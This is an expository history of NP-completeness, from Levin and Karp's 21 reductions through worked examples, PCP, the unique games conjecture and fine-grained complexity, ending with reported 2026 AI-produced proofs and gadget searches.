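Levin's short list of problems probably mattered more. He says the area became popular once Karp had found reductions to many interesting problems. Levin's own six did not include circuit minimization, which Soviet researchers had been arguing about for almost twenty years. Their attachment to that problem also delayed his paper, though probably not by much, since he submitted it within about a year of his first talks.

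Levin was also in no position to build a field. The secret police and the Communist Party committee kept him out of graduate school in 1970, despite Kolmogorov's support. He wrote a thesis anyway. All the reviewers recommended it, but the council in Novosibirsk rejected it, in about 1973 by Slissenko's recollection. Trakhtenbrot attributes the rejection to political accusations and Slissenko to antisemitism. The thesis was about probability and information, so the council was not judging his work on universal problems. But Levin could not supervise students or attend conferences abroad, and he emigrated in 1978.

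There is little evidence that Yablonski held back this particular work. He held influential positions in the bodies that coordinated mathematical research, and Trakhtenbrot says that Barzdin, who did not share Yablonski's scientific preferences, waited many years for his doctorate as a result. This must have made complexity theory a risky choice for a young mathematician. Yet Levin's paper appeared in a respected journal, and Trakhtenbrot knew of no formal response to it from Yablonski's side.

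Isolation affected all Soviet complexity researchers. Soviet libraries did not have the conference proceedings containing Cook's paper, and researchers in Leningrad and Novosibirsk relied on volumes that Albert Meyer later sent them from the United States. Slissenko and a colleague organized the first Soviet workshop on computational complexity only in 1980. By then, many of those who had worked on perebor had moved to other fields, and some had left the country.

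Karp published 21 problems with reductions and Levin published six without, which may partly explain why their papers were received differently. But Karp also had a professorship at Berkeley, students, freedom to travel and readers who could already get hold of Cook's paper. We can't tell from two cases with so many differences how much each one contributed. Cook's paper makes a somewhat better comparison with Karp's, because the two had much the same readers. It contained proofs but few problems, and Trakhtenbrot says that researchers in the United States fully appreciated it only after Karp's paper came out. Karp's paper followed within a year, however, so nobody knows how much influence Cook's would have had without it.

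## Karp's 21 problems and his method of proof

When Karp read Cook's paper in 1971, he was a professor at Berkeley and had worked on combinatorial optimization for more than a decade. By March 1972 he had shown that a range of problems about routes, packing, scheduling and colouring are as hard as SAT. The proofs all follow the same two steps, so a reader who had worked through a few could write another.

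### How Karp came to the result

In *The Mysteries of Algorithms*, Karp recalls that he was not following complexity theory very closely at the time. Cook's paper caught his attention because it "made a connection with real-world problems". He knew of people who wanted to solve instances of SAT, and Cook's other examples seemed similarly practical.

Karp already had most of what he needed to extend the result. Edmonds had raised the possibility, in his paper on matching, that some optimization problems have no good algorithm, and Karp told Papadimitriou that a day he spent with Edmonds was perhaps the most eye-opening of his life. Dantzig had suggested that integer programming might be universal. Reading the textbook by Hartley Rogers, who had taught him probability at Harvard, had led Karp to wonder about reductions under tighter limits, but according to his memoir he had not yet thought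 of using them to classify combinatorial problems.

Karp saw from Cook's theorem that a fast algorithm for SAT would also solve virtually all the hard problems he had met in optimization, once he had rephrased them as yes-or-no questions by adding a budget. For example, instead of asking for the shortest tour, one asks whether there is a tour of length at most k. Karp then guessed that the converse held for many of these problems, making them as universal as SAT. He told Papadimitriou that he felt convinced of this from the start. He easily found most of the reductions he wanted.

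Karp first presented them at an informal seminar at Knuth's home, a few months before the IBM symposium. Most listeners grasped their significance, but one eminent complexity theorist felt that Karp was "merely giving a bunch of examples". Karp concedes that this was right in a sense. In *P Versus NP*, he describes the 1972 paper as demonstrating a technique. People learned the technique from the examples, so the two descriptions are compatible.

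### The recipe

To prove that a problem B is NP-complete, one does two things:

1. Show that B is in NP, by describing a certificate for yes answers and a polynomial-time way to check it.
2. Take a problem A that is already known to be NP-complete, and give a polynomial-time translation that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer.

The second step requires proving that if the original instance has a solution, so does the new one, and vice versa. A translation that turned every formula into the same yes instance of B would meet the first requirement but not the second.

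One translation is enough because reductions chain together and every problem in NP translates into SAT. The Cook–Levin theorem also provides a translation from B back to SAT, because B is in NP. Among 21 problems there are 420 possible translations from one problem to another, and 20 of them, combined with the Cook–Levin theorem, are enough to produce the rest.

*Karp Demystified*, a student draft by O'Harrow, Lakhanpal and colleagues (2020), points out that Karp built this shortcut into his definition. He called a problem complete if it is in NP and SAT reduces to it. Cook's theorem makes this equivalent to the modern definition, but Karp's version is the one that someone with a new problem can check directly.

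Karp also kept his proofs short by leaving out the details of encoding. Formally, a reduction turns one string of symbols into another. As O'Harrow and colleagues explain, Karp set out general conditions under which it is enough to describe a translation between graphs, sets or numbers, and left readers to check that each of his translations met them.

Without the first step, the recipe proves only that a problem is NP-hard. One of Karp's three examples is deciding whether two regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) describe the same set. 3SAT reduces to this problem, but nobody knows a short certificate showing that two expressions agree on every string, so Karp did not call it complete.

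### The tree

Karp arranged his problems in a tree with SAT at the root. Each of the other twenty comes from a problem nearer the root.

| Problem | Question | Translated from |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 integer programming | Can variables that are each 0 or 1 satisfy a set of linear constraints? | SAT |
| Clique | Does a graph have k vertices that are all joined to one another? | SAT |
| 3SAT | Can a formula with at most three literals per clause be true? | SAT |
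| Set packing | Do the given sets include k that have no elements in common? | Clique |
| Vertex cover | Can k vertices include an end of every edge? | Clique |
| Set covering | Can k of the given sets together contain every element? | Vertex cover |
| Feedback vertex set | Can removing k vertices from a directed graph break every cycle? | Vertex cover |
| Feedback arc set | Can removing k arrows from a directed graph break every cycle? | Vertex cover |
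| Directed Hamiltonian circuit | Can a round trip along the arrows visit every vertex exactly once? | Vertex cover |
| Undirected Hamiltonian circuit | Can a round trip along edges visit every vertex exactly once? | Directed Hamiltonian circuit |
| Chromatic number | Are k colours enough to colour a graph? | 3SAT |
| Clique cover | Can one divide the vertices of a graph into k cliques? | Chromatic number |
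| Exact cover | Can some of the given sets contain every element exactly once? | Chromatic number |
| Hitting set | Can one choose elements so that each given set contains exactly one of them? | Exact cover |
| Steiner tree | Can edges with a total cost of at most k connect certain vertices? | Exact cover |
| 3-dimensional matching | Given possible triples of worker, job and machine, can some of them use each exactly once? | Exact cover |
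| Knapsack | Do some of the given numbers add up to a target? | Exact cover |
| Job sequencing | Can one order jobs with deadlines so that the penalties for lateness are at most k? | Knapsack |
| Partition | Can one divide the given numbers into two groups with equal sums? | Knapsack |
| Max cut | Can one divide the vertices into two groups so that the edges between them weigh at least W? | Partition |

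The longest branch has six links and ends at max cut. Some links do little more than restate the problem. Replacing each vertex with the set of edges that touch it turns vertex cover into set covering. Writing each clause as an inequality turns SAT into 0–1 integer programming. For example, "x or not y" becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1, which fails only when x is 0 and y is 1. The link from SAT proved Dantzig's suggestion about integer programming, at least for problems in NP.

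Karp also listed problems in P, and several differ only slightly from problems in the tree. Finding the lightest cut is in P, but finding the heaviest is NP-complete. Matching workers to jobs is in P, but matching workers, jobs and machines in triples is NP-complete. Covering every vertex with k edges is in P, but covering every edge with k vertices is NP-complete. Herrmann (1973), in *On Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, looked for a general test to tell the two kinds apart but did not find one. He warned that a problem can look harder than it is. One example is picking a different representative from each of m sets. This is possible, by a classical theorem, exactly when any k of the sets contain at least k elements between them. Checking this directly means going through all 2ᵐ collections of sets, but a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

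### From a formula to a clique

The formula (x or y) and (not x or y) and (x or not y) is satisfied only when both variables are true. Cook's construction for the subgraph problem, without the extra pieces, turns this formula into an instance of clique with a vertex for each of the six literals: x₁ and y₁ from the first clause, not-x₂ and y₂ from the second, and x₃ and not-y₃ from the third.

There are 12 pairs of vertices from different clauses. Four of these are contradictions: x₁ with not-x₂, x₃ with not-x₂, y₁ with not-y₃, and y₂ with not-y₃. The construction joins the other eight pairs with edges.

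| Clauses | Edges |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x₁–y₂, y₁–not-x₂, y₁–y₂ |
| 1 and 3 | x₁–x₃, x₁–not-y₃, y₁–x₃ |
| 2 and 3 | not-x₂–not-y₃, y₂–x₃ |

The translated question is whether this graph has a clique of three vertices, one for each clause. It has two, {x₁, y₂, x₃} and {y₁, y₂, x₃}, and both correspond to setting x and y to true.

The same holds for any formula. If an assignment satisfies the formula, picking one true literal from each clause gives a clique with one vertex per clause. Conversely, the literals in any such clique can all be true together, so the formula is satisfiable.

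Adding the clause (not x or not y) makes the formula unsatisfiable. The graph then has 8 vertices and 16 edges. Its largest clique has three vertices, one short of the four required, because no assignment satisfies more than three of the four clauses.

Clique is in NP because a list of the clique's k vertices is a certificate, and checking that every pair is joined takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Together with the reduction, this proves that Clique is NP-complete.

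### From a clique to a vertex cover

A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. If the edges are corridors and the vertices are junctions, guards posted at the junctions in a vertex cover can watch every corridor.

The translation from clique uses the complement of the graph, which has the same vertices and edges exactly where the original has none. Six vertices form 15 pairs, so the complement of the graph above has 15 − 8 = 7 edges. Three of these edges join the two literals within a clause, and the other four join contradictory literals.

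If three vertices form a clique in the original graph, the complement has no edges between them. Every edge of the complement therefore has at least one end among the other three vertices, so those three form a cover. For example, the clique {x₁, y₂, x₃} leaves y₁, not-x₂ and not-y₃, which together touch all seven edges. Conversely, the vertices outside a cover have no edges between them in the complement, so they form a clique in the original.

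A graph with N vertices has a clique of size k exactly when its complement has a vertex cover of size N − k. A formula with p clauses of three literals each produces a graph with 3p vertices, which must have a clique of size p for the formula to be satisfiable, so, as Herrmann notes, the cover has size 2p. The certificate for vertex cover is again a list of vertices.

### From a formula to a sum

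Clique and vertex cover are both about graphs, so it is not too surprising that one translates into the other. Karp's knapsack problem is about arithmetic. The task is to decide whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to exactly a given target. Herrmann already used the problem's present name, subset sum. Subset sum is the special case of the packing problem described earlier in which every item's value equals its weight and the limits W and V both equal the target. The more general packing problem is therefore also NP-hard.

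Karp reduces exact cover to knapsack. Suppose the elements are a, b, c and d. Each set becomes a four-digit number with a 1 for each element it contains, so {a, b} becomes 1100 and {c, d} becomes 0011. If a group of sets contains every element exactly once, their numbers add up to the target, 1111, as these two do.

The addition must not carry. The sets {c, d}, {b, d} and {b, c, d} have no exact cover because none of them contains a. But in binary their numbers are 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 15, or 1111. In decimal the same digits give 11, 101 and 111, which add up to only 223. A base larger than the number of sets always prevents carrying.

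The same technique can translate a formula directly. For the three clauses above, each number has one digit for each variable and one for each clause.

| Number | x | y | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x false | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Spare 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
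| Spare 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Target** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **2** | **2** |

The first two digits of the target force one to choose exactly one number for x and one for y, which amounts to choosing an assignment. The sum's digit for each clause is then the number of true literals in that clause. If this digit is 2, it already matches the target. If it is 1, adding the spare number makes it 2, and if it is 0, adding the spare number makes it only 1. No column adds up to more than 3, so nothing carries.

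With both variables true, 10,101 + 1,110 = 11,211, and adding the second and third spare numbers gives the target, 11,222. None of the other 127 subsets of the seven numbers adds up to it. With x true and y false, for instance, the sum is 11,102, and no spare number can raise the 0 to a 2.

For 3SAT, the target has the digit 3 for each clause, and each clause has two spare numbers. A formula with 60 variables and 200 clauses gives 520 numbers of up to 260 digits, which a program can write out quickly. The table method for knapsack would need more than 10²⁵⁹ columns, and writing the instance in unary would take exponential time.

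Two more short reductions lead from here to the bottom of the tree. The first is to partition, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The seven numbers in the table add up to 22,333, and adding an eighth number, 111, raises the total to 22,444, which is twice the target. If the eight numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, each group adds up to 11,222, and the group without the extra 111 solves the original problem. Conversely, given a solution to the original problem, putting the extra 111 with the remaining numbers gives two groups with equal sums.

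The corresponding max cut problem uses a graph with a vertex for each of the eight numbers and an edge between every pair, weighted by the product of the two numbers. If the vertices are split into two groups whose numbers add up to a and b, the edges between the groups have total weight a × b. Since a + b is always 22,444, this product is largest when both are 11,222. The original formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the graph has a cut of weight at least 125,933,284.

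### Lawler, Tarjan and the Cornell seminar

Karp could not prove that the undirected Hamiltonian circuit problem is NP-complete. Robert Tarjan and Karp's Berkeley colleague Eugene Lawler independently supplied the reduction. In Karp's tree of reductions, the problem follows the directed version. The usual reduction replaces each vertex v with a path of three vertices, v-in, v-middle and v-out, and each arrow from u to v with an edge between u-out and v-in.

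A round trip has to visit every middle vertex, and it can pass through one only from "in" to "out" or from "out" to "in". After leaving by an "out" vertex, it can only go to an "in" vertex, so it keeps the same direction all the way round and matches a trip along the arrows. A round trip that runs the other way matches one when read backwards. A directed graph with 20 vertices and 50 arrows becomes an undirected graph with 60 vertices and 90 edges.

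Johnson reports that most of the proofs were Karp's own and that Karp's paper attributes a few to Lawler, Tarjan and "the Algorithms Seminar at Cornell". Herrmann called the paper's reduction from vertex cover to directed Hamiltonian circuit "rather complicated" and gave a more compact one from SAT.

Others were using the method before they heard Karp speak. Johnson, then a graduate student at MIT, told Karp over lunch at the symposium that he had proved bin packing complete. The problem is to decide whether given numbers, none greater than 1, fit into k bins that each hold a total of 1. If there are two bins and the numbers add up to 2, they fit only if they split into two groups that each add up to 1, so bin packing contains a version of subset sum as a special case. Johnson said he was embarrassed by how trivial his proof was compared with Karp's.

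Accounts of the paper disagree about how many problems it added. Herrmann wrote in 1973 that Karp had listed 21, which is right if one counts SAT along with the twenty in the table. Johnson writes that Karp proved 19 "additional" problems complete, presumably because Cook had already dealt with 3SAT as well as SAT. If one also leaves out clique, which Johnson credits to Cook, the count is 18. The blog post *Favorite Theorems* (2005) incorrectly gives 21 problems besides SAT.

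They also disagree about the date of the symposium. Karp twice gives April 1972, once adding "as I recall", while Johnson gives March. The full title of the proceedings, *Complexity of Computer Computations*, includes the dates 20–22 March 1972, so Johnson is right.

### The three problems Karp could not classify

Karp wrote in his abstract, which *Favorite Theorems* reprints, that his theorems "strongly suggest, but do not imply" that the problems will remain intractable. At the end of the paper he listed three problems in NP that he could neither prove complete nor solve in polynomial time: linear programming (in the form of deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution), recognizing composite numbers, and graph isomorphism. In the 2012 interview, Papadimitriou named factoring instead of linear programming, apparently from memory.

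Khachiyan's algorithm put linear programming in P in 1979, and recognizing composite numbers was shown to be in P in 2002. In hindsight, both were poor candidates for completeness, because their "no" answers also have short certificates. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them gives a contradiction. For example, adding x ≥ 2 and −x ≥ −1 gives 0 ≥ 1. For composite numbers, a "no" answer means that the number is prime, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that primes have short proofs of primality. If either problem were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have short proofs of its "no" answers, which most theorists doubt.

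Graph isomorphism still has no known polynomial-time algorithm and has not been proved NP-complete. Nobody knows a short ordinary proof that two graphs differ in more than the names of their vertices, but a prover can convince a doubter by answering questions. The doubter secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles the names of its vertices and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs differ, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If they do not, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

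This method, due to Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, is one of several results that theorists combined in 1987 to show that graph isomorphism is probably not NP-complete. *Favorite Theorems* explains that if it were, the polynomial-time hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is a series of classes that begins with P and NP, and most theorists believe that each level contains problems the levels below do not. In 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm for graph isomorphism whose running time is n raised to a polynomial in log n, only slightly more than polynomial. If graph isomorphism were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have an algorithm nearly as fast.

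Papadimitriou remarked to Karp that most problems turn out to be either NP-complete or in P, so when a proof of NP-completeness fails, one starts to suspect a fast algorithm exists. Two of Karp's three problems fit this pattern, although finding a fast algorithm took seven years for one and thirty for the other.

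## How reductions were extended after 1972

Each problem proved NP-complete became a possible starting point for later proofs. Within ten years, Lenstra, Rinnooy Kan and van Emde Boas (1982), in *An Appraisal of Computational Complexity for Operations Researchers*, described a tree of hundreds of proofs and a "surprisingly sharp borderline" between easy and hard problems. Researchers found much of that borderline by applying Karp's method to narrower and narrower sets of instances.

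### Restricted cases

A problem that is NP-complete for graphs in general may still be easy for the graphs that arise in practice. Maps, for instance, give planar graphs, which can be drawn without edges crossing. In 1973 Larry Stockmeyer proved that 3-colouring is NP-complete even for these. He drew an arbitrary graph on the page and replaced each crossing with a planar gadget. In every 3-colouring of the gadget, opposite corners have the same colour, while neighbouring corners can match or differ, so the gadget preserves the constraint from each edge. With four colours the planar problem is trivial, because every planar graph has a 4-colouring.

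Another restriction limits the degree, the number of edges that meet at a vertex. Planar 3-colouring remains NP-complete when the maximum degree is 4. When the maximum is 3 it is easy, because a theorem of 1941 guarantees a 3-colouring unless the graph contains four vertices all joined to one another. In edge colouring, edges that meet must have different colours. Lenstra and colleagues explain that a graph of maximum degree m always needs either m or m + 1 colours, and that Ian Holyer proved that deciding which is NP-complete, even when m = 3.

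Formulas can be restricted in a similar way, by limiting how often each variable occurs. If x occurs in five clauses, one can replace it with a separate variable for each occurrence, x₁ to x₅, and add the clauses "not x₁ or x₂", "not x₂ or x₃" and so on, ending with "not x₅ or x₁". The added clauses force the five variables to be equal, and each variable now occurs only three times.

The natural way to restrict a problem about numbers is to keep the numbers small. Knapsack then becomes easy, because the table method takes polynomial time, but the travelling salesman problem stays hard even when every distance is 1 or 2. If two cities are at distance 1 when a graph has an edge between them and at distance 2 otherwise, a tour of all n cities with length n exists exactly when the graph has a Hamiltonian circuit. In 1978 Garey and Johnson called problems that stay NP-complete with small numbers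 NP-complete "in the strong sense".

### Problems in between

Papadimitriou remarked to Karp that most problems are either NP-complete or in P. In 1975 Richard Ladner proved that, if P ≠ NP, NP also contains problems of neither kind. He built one by modifying SAT so that, as instances get longer, ranges of lengths where the answers are those of SAT alternate with ranges where every answer is no.

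Each "on" stretch lasts until the next polynomial-time algorithm on a list gives a wrong answer. This must happen eventually, or SAT would be in P. Each "off" stretch lasts until the next reduction from SAT fails. This must also happen, or SAT would reduce to a problem with only finitely many yes instances and so would be in P. To keep the problem in NP, the switching procedure checks only very short instances for mistakes, which makes the stretches very long.

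The problem Ladner constructed is as contrived as those used to prove the hierarchy theorem. Graph isomorphism and factoring are the natural problems most often suggested as intermediate, but a proof that either is intermediate would also prove P ≠ NP.

Thomas Schaefer found a large family of problems with nothing in between. In 1978 he considered formulas built from any fixed set of constraint types on true-or-false variables, such as "exactly one of these three is true". He proved that every such set gives a problem that is either in P or NP-complete, and that it is in P only if all the constraints fit one of six descriptions:

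- setting every variable to false satisfies them
- setting every variable to true satisfies them
- they are equivalent to clauses with at most one un-negated literal
- they are equivalent to clauses with at most one negated literal
- they are equivalent to clauses of two literals
- they are equivalent to equations modulo 2

Mathematicians later explained the division by asking whether solutions can be combined into new ones. If three assignments satisfy a formula with two literals per clause, giving each variable its majority value also satisfies it. Otherwise, both literals of some clause would be false under the majority values. Each would then be false in at least two of the three assignments, so at least one assignment would make both false and fail to satisfy the clause. With three literals per clause, the majority can fail. The three assignments that make exactly one variable true all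 satisfy "x or y or z", but their majority makes all three variables false.

Tomás Feder and Moshe Vardi conjectured in 1993 that the same dichotomy holds when variables can take any finite number of values, a class of problems that includes 3-colouring. Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk independently proved it in 2017. Their criterion is again whether the constraints allow a suitable way of combining solutions. For 3-colouring, the only way to combine solutions is to copy one of them, with or without renaming the colours.

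### Other classes

Other classes have problems that play the part SAT plays for NP, but the reductions had to change.

A machine that solves a problem in PSPACE is limited to polynomial memory but can run for exponentially many steps, so the table from the Cook–Levin proof would have exponentially many rows. In 1973 Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer instead used quantified formulas, in which "there is" and "for all" can alternate, and showed that deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete. To express that a machine gets from configuration A to configuration B in 2ᵏ steps, the formula states that there is a midpoint M such that, for both of the pairs (A, M) and (M, B), the machine gets from the first to the second in 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. The "for both" allows a single copy of the shorter formula to cover the two halves. A run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps therefore takes 100 halvings, whereas writing out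 each half separately would take 2¹⁰⁰ copies.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined #P, the class of problems that ask how many certificates an instance has. Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula is #P-complete, because the Cook–Levin formula has exactly one satisfying assignment for each accepted certificate. Reductions between counting problems have to keep track of the number of solutions. The hand translation of 3-colouring into a formula does this only if it includes the clauses that forbid giving a vertex two colours. Without those clauses, the formula for two vertices joined by an edge is still satisfiable, but it has 12 satisfying assignments instead of 6.

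Valiant also proved that counting the ways to match n workers to n jobs is #P-complete, although finding one such matching is in P. A translation that preserved the count could not have proved this unless P = NP, because it would turn unsatisfiable formulas, and only those, into instances with no matching, which can be recognized in polynomial time. Valiant's reduction instead uses matching counts as a subroutine and calculates the number of satisfying assignments from the results.

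The third case is a search problem whose yes-or-no version is trivial. Nash, who wrote the cipher letters, proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, a set of possibly random strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, but finding one may be hard. In 1994 Papadimitriou defined a class, PPAD, for problems whose solutions exist because a path with a beginning must also have an end. Its basic complete problem concerns a huge directed graph in which each vertex has at most one arrow in and one out, and a short program computes the neighbours of any vertex. The task is to find another endpoint, given the start of one path. In 2005 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou reduced this problem to finding approximate equilibria, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games. Like Levin's reductions, these translate solutions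 back to the original problem. Their gadgets are small games that use the players' equilibrium probabilities to add, multiply or compare numbers.

### A gap for the travelling salesman

Someone who cannot find the shortest tour may accept one that is at most twice as long. Johnson credits a 1974 paper by Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez as the first to show that guaranteeing a solution within such a limit can be as hard as finding an exact one.

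If a polynomial-time algorithm always found a tour at most k times as long as the shortest, it could be used to decide the Hamiltonian circuit problem, and P would equal NP. The reduction turns each vertex of an n-vertex graph into a city and sets the distance between two cities to 1 if the graph has an edge between them and to kn otherwise. If the graph has a Hamiltonian circuit, the shortest tour has length n, so the algorithm finds one of length at most kn. If not, every tour includes at least one step of length kn and has total length at least kn + n − 1. For n = 10 and k = 5, the algorithm returns a tour of length at most 50 in the first case and at least 59 in the second.

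The argument depends on distances that violate the triangle inequality, the condition that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. When distances satisfy this condition, an algorithm that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the optimal length. Distances of 1 and 2 would satisfy it, but the tour lengths in the two cases would then be n and n + 1, whose ratio approaches 1 as n grows.

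Even that small difference rules out a fully polynomial approximation scheme unless P = NP. Such a scheme, which knapsack has, takes a permitted relative error ε along with the instance and runs in time polynomial in both the instance's length and 1/ε. With distances 1 and 2, the optimal tour of n cities has length at most 2n, so a scheme with ε set to 1/(2n + 1) would find a tour less than one unit too long. Since lengths are whole numbers, that tour would be optimal. Johnson notes that no strongly NP-hard optimization problem can have such a scheme unless P = NP.

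### The PCP theorem

For most problems, nobody could make the gap large. In the Cook–Levin formula the gap is small because, when the checker rejects a certificate, the table of its run still satisfies every clause except the one that requires acceptance. For the ten-digit instance described earlier, that is one false clause in about ten million, and the fraction gets smaller as instances grow. An algorithm that satisfies 99 per cent of the clauses whenever all of them can be satisfied would therefore not reveal whether a formula is satisfiable.

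The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy completed in 1992, removes this obstacle. It states that every problem in NP has certificates that a randomized checker can test by reading only a fixed number of bits, however long the certificate. The checker chooses which bits to read using a number of coin tosses proportional to log n. Some certificate always passes if the answer is yes, and every certificate fails with probability at least 1/2 if the answer is no.

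One gets a gap by writing all the possible tests into one formula:

1. With c log₂ n coin tosses there are only nᶜ possible tests, so a program can list them all in polynomial time.
2. Each bit of the certificate becomes a variable. If a test reads ten bits, at most 1,024 clauses of ten literals can express it, one for each combination of bits that fails.
3. Splitting these clauses as in the reduction from SAT to 3SAT gives at most 8,192 clauses of three literals per test.

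If the answer is yes, some assignment satisfies the whole formula. If the answer is no, every assignment fails at least half the tests, and each failed test contains at least one false clause, so at least 1/16,384 of the clauses are false, whatever the size of the instance.

Reductions from 1972 can then transfer the gap to other problems. In the translation from formulas to cliques, the number of vertices in the largest clique equals the largest number of clauses that can be true together, so a constant gap for clauses becomes a constant gap for cliques. Later proofs made the gap for cliques far larger. Johnson reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the largest clique within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0. With ε = 0.1 and a million vertices, this factor is about 250,000. For comparison, an algorithm that returns a single vertex is within a factor of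 a million.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The PCP theorem did not settle the exact limit of approximation for some problems, including vertex cover. A simple algorithm finds a cover at most twice the smallest size, and nobody could prove that a better guarantee is NP-hard. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a stronger starting point for reductions, a problem whose instances are lists of two-variable equations such as x − y = 3 modulo a prime q. He conjectured that for every small ε there is a q for which it is NP-hard to distinguish lists where a fraction 1 − ε of the equations can hold together from lists where at most a fraction ε can.

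Deciding whether all the equations can hold is easy, because the value of one variable determines its neighbours' values, and so on, as in 2-colouring. The hard case must therefore include a few equations that cannot hold along with the rest. If the unique games conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, the factor of 2 for vertex cover is the best possible, and so is the factor of about 0.878 that Michel Goemans and David Williamson achieved for max cut. More generally, one standard method would give the best possible guarantee for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible.

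Opinion on the conjecture was divided until 2018, when Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a series of papers that went about halfway to proving it. Irit Dinur and Guy Kindler co-wrote two of the papers. Boaz Barak, previously a prominent doubter of the conjecture, called the work very strong evidence for it, according to *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018).

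In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written manuscript that claims a full proof. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, attributes the claimed proof to a new gadget that lets a theorem from the earlier work apply unchanged. The manuscript comes with a formal proof in Lean, but Xie did not compile it, and the manuscript had not been peer reviewed. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), from the same month, still treats the statement as a conjecture.

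### Reductions that preserve running times

Polynomial-time reductions cannot explain why no one has improved on an n² algorithm, since they may take n² steps or more. Fine-grained complexity uses reductions that keep track of the exponent in the running time. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) describes the field's method as linking many problems to a few core ones and conjecturing that the known algorithms for the core problems are nearly optimal.

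One core problem is orthogonal vectors. Given two lists of N strings of binary digits, is there a pair, one from each list, with no position where both have a 1? Comparing all pairs takes about N² comparisons. Ryan Williams reduced SAT to this problem in 2005. For a formula with 60 variables, his reduction works as follows:

1. Divide the variables into two halves and list all 2³⁰ assignments to each half.
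2. Turn each partial assignment into a string with one digit per clause, which is 0 if the assignment already makes the clause true and 1 if it does not.
3. Look for a pair of strings with no shared 1. Together, the two partial assignments satisfy every clause.

Checking all pairs takes 2⁶⁰ comparisons, no better than exhaustive search. An algorithm that took N^1.5 steps would need only about 2⁴⁵. The reduction takes exponential time, whereas Karp's reductions had to run in polynomial time, but 2³⁰ steps is small compared with the number the faster algorithm would save.

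Any such improvement for orthogonal vectors would have contradicted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), the conjecture that there is no constant ε > 0 for which k-SAT on n variables can be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) time for every k. The weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Hundreds of papers relied on one or the other. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic posted in October 2026 would refute both, because the exponent in their running time is proportional to n log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n.

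Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked its proof that the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false in Lean on 17 October and published it on 26 October. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version has a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes ETH. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organizing an independent review with Williams, but wrote that their involvement is not a certification. In November, Chukhin still described the hypotheses only as "announced to be false".

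The reductions remain correct even if the refutations stand. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give one for SAT, but not the other way round, so Chukhin lists the conjecture for orthogonal vectors as open. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results based on ETH still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990. This hypothesis states that SAT on inputs of length L has no algorithm taking 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0.

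The more a reduction enlarges the instance, the weaker the lower bound it gives on running time. The reduction to 3-colouring turns a formula with s variables and clauses into a graph whose size n is proportional to s, so the bound for 3-colouring is exponential in n. The reduction to planar 3SAT may have to replace about s² crossings, so n can grow to about s² and the bound is exponential only in √n.

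Fast algorithms for 3SAT would also carry over to some other problems, including vertex cover. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies an obstacle for problems whose solutions must form a connected set of vertices. The natural way of expressing connectedness in clauses takes about n log n variables, and with that many variables the new algorithms no longer run in less than 2ⁿ time.

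### Gadgets found by AI systems

A gadget is a small finite object whose properties a computer can check, so it suits automated search. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) searched for gadgets for the travelling salesman problem with the triangle inequality and for max-k-cut, the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with k colours to maximise the total weight of edges between different colours. They used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. Ni (2026) later improved the max-k-cut results in *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut*, also with an AI system.

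| Problem | Earlier bound | Nagda and colleagues | Ni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-3-cut | 16/17 ≈ 0.941 | 0.965 | 27/29 ≈ 0.931 |
| Max-4-cut | 0.988 | 0.987 | 45/47 ≈ 0.957 |
| Travelling salesman | 117/116 | 111/110 | |

Each number is an approximation factor that is NP-hard to beat. Smaller numbers are stronger results for max-k-cut, while larger numbers are stronger for the travelling salesman problem. AlphaEvolve's result for max-3-cut improved on those from earlier gadgets, but not on the 16/17 that other researchers obtained in 2012 from a specially designed PCP.

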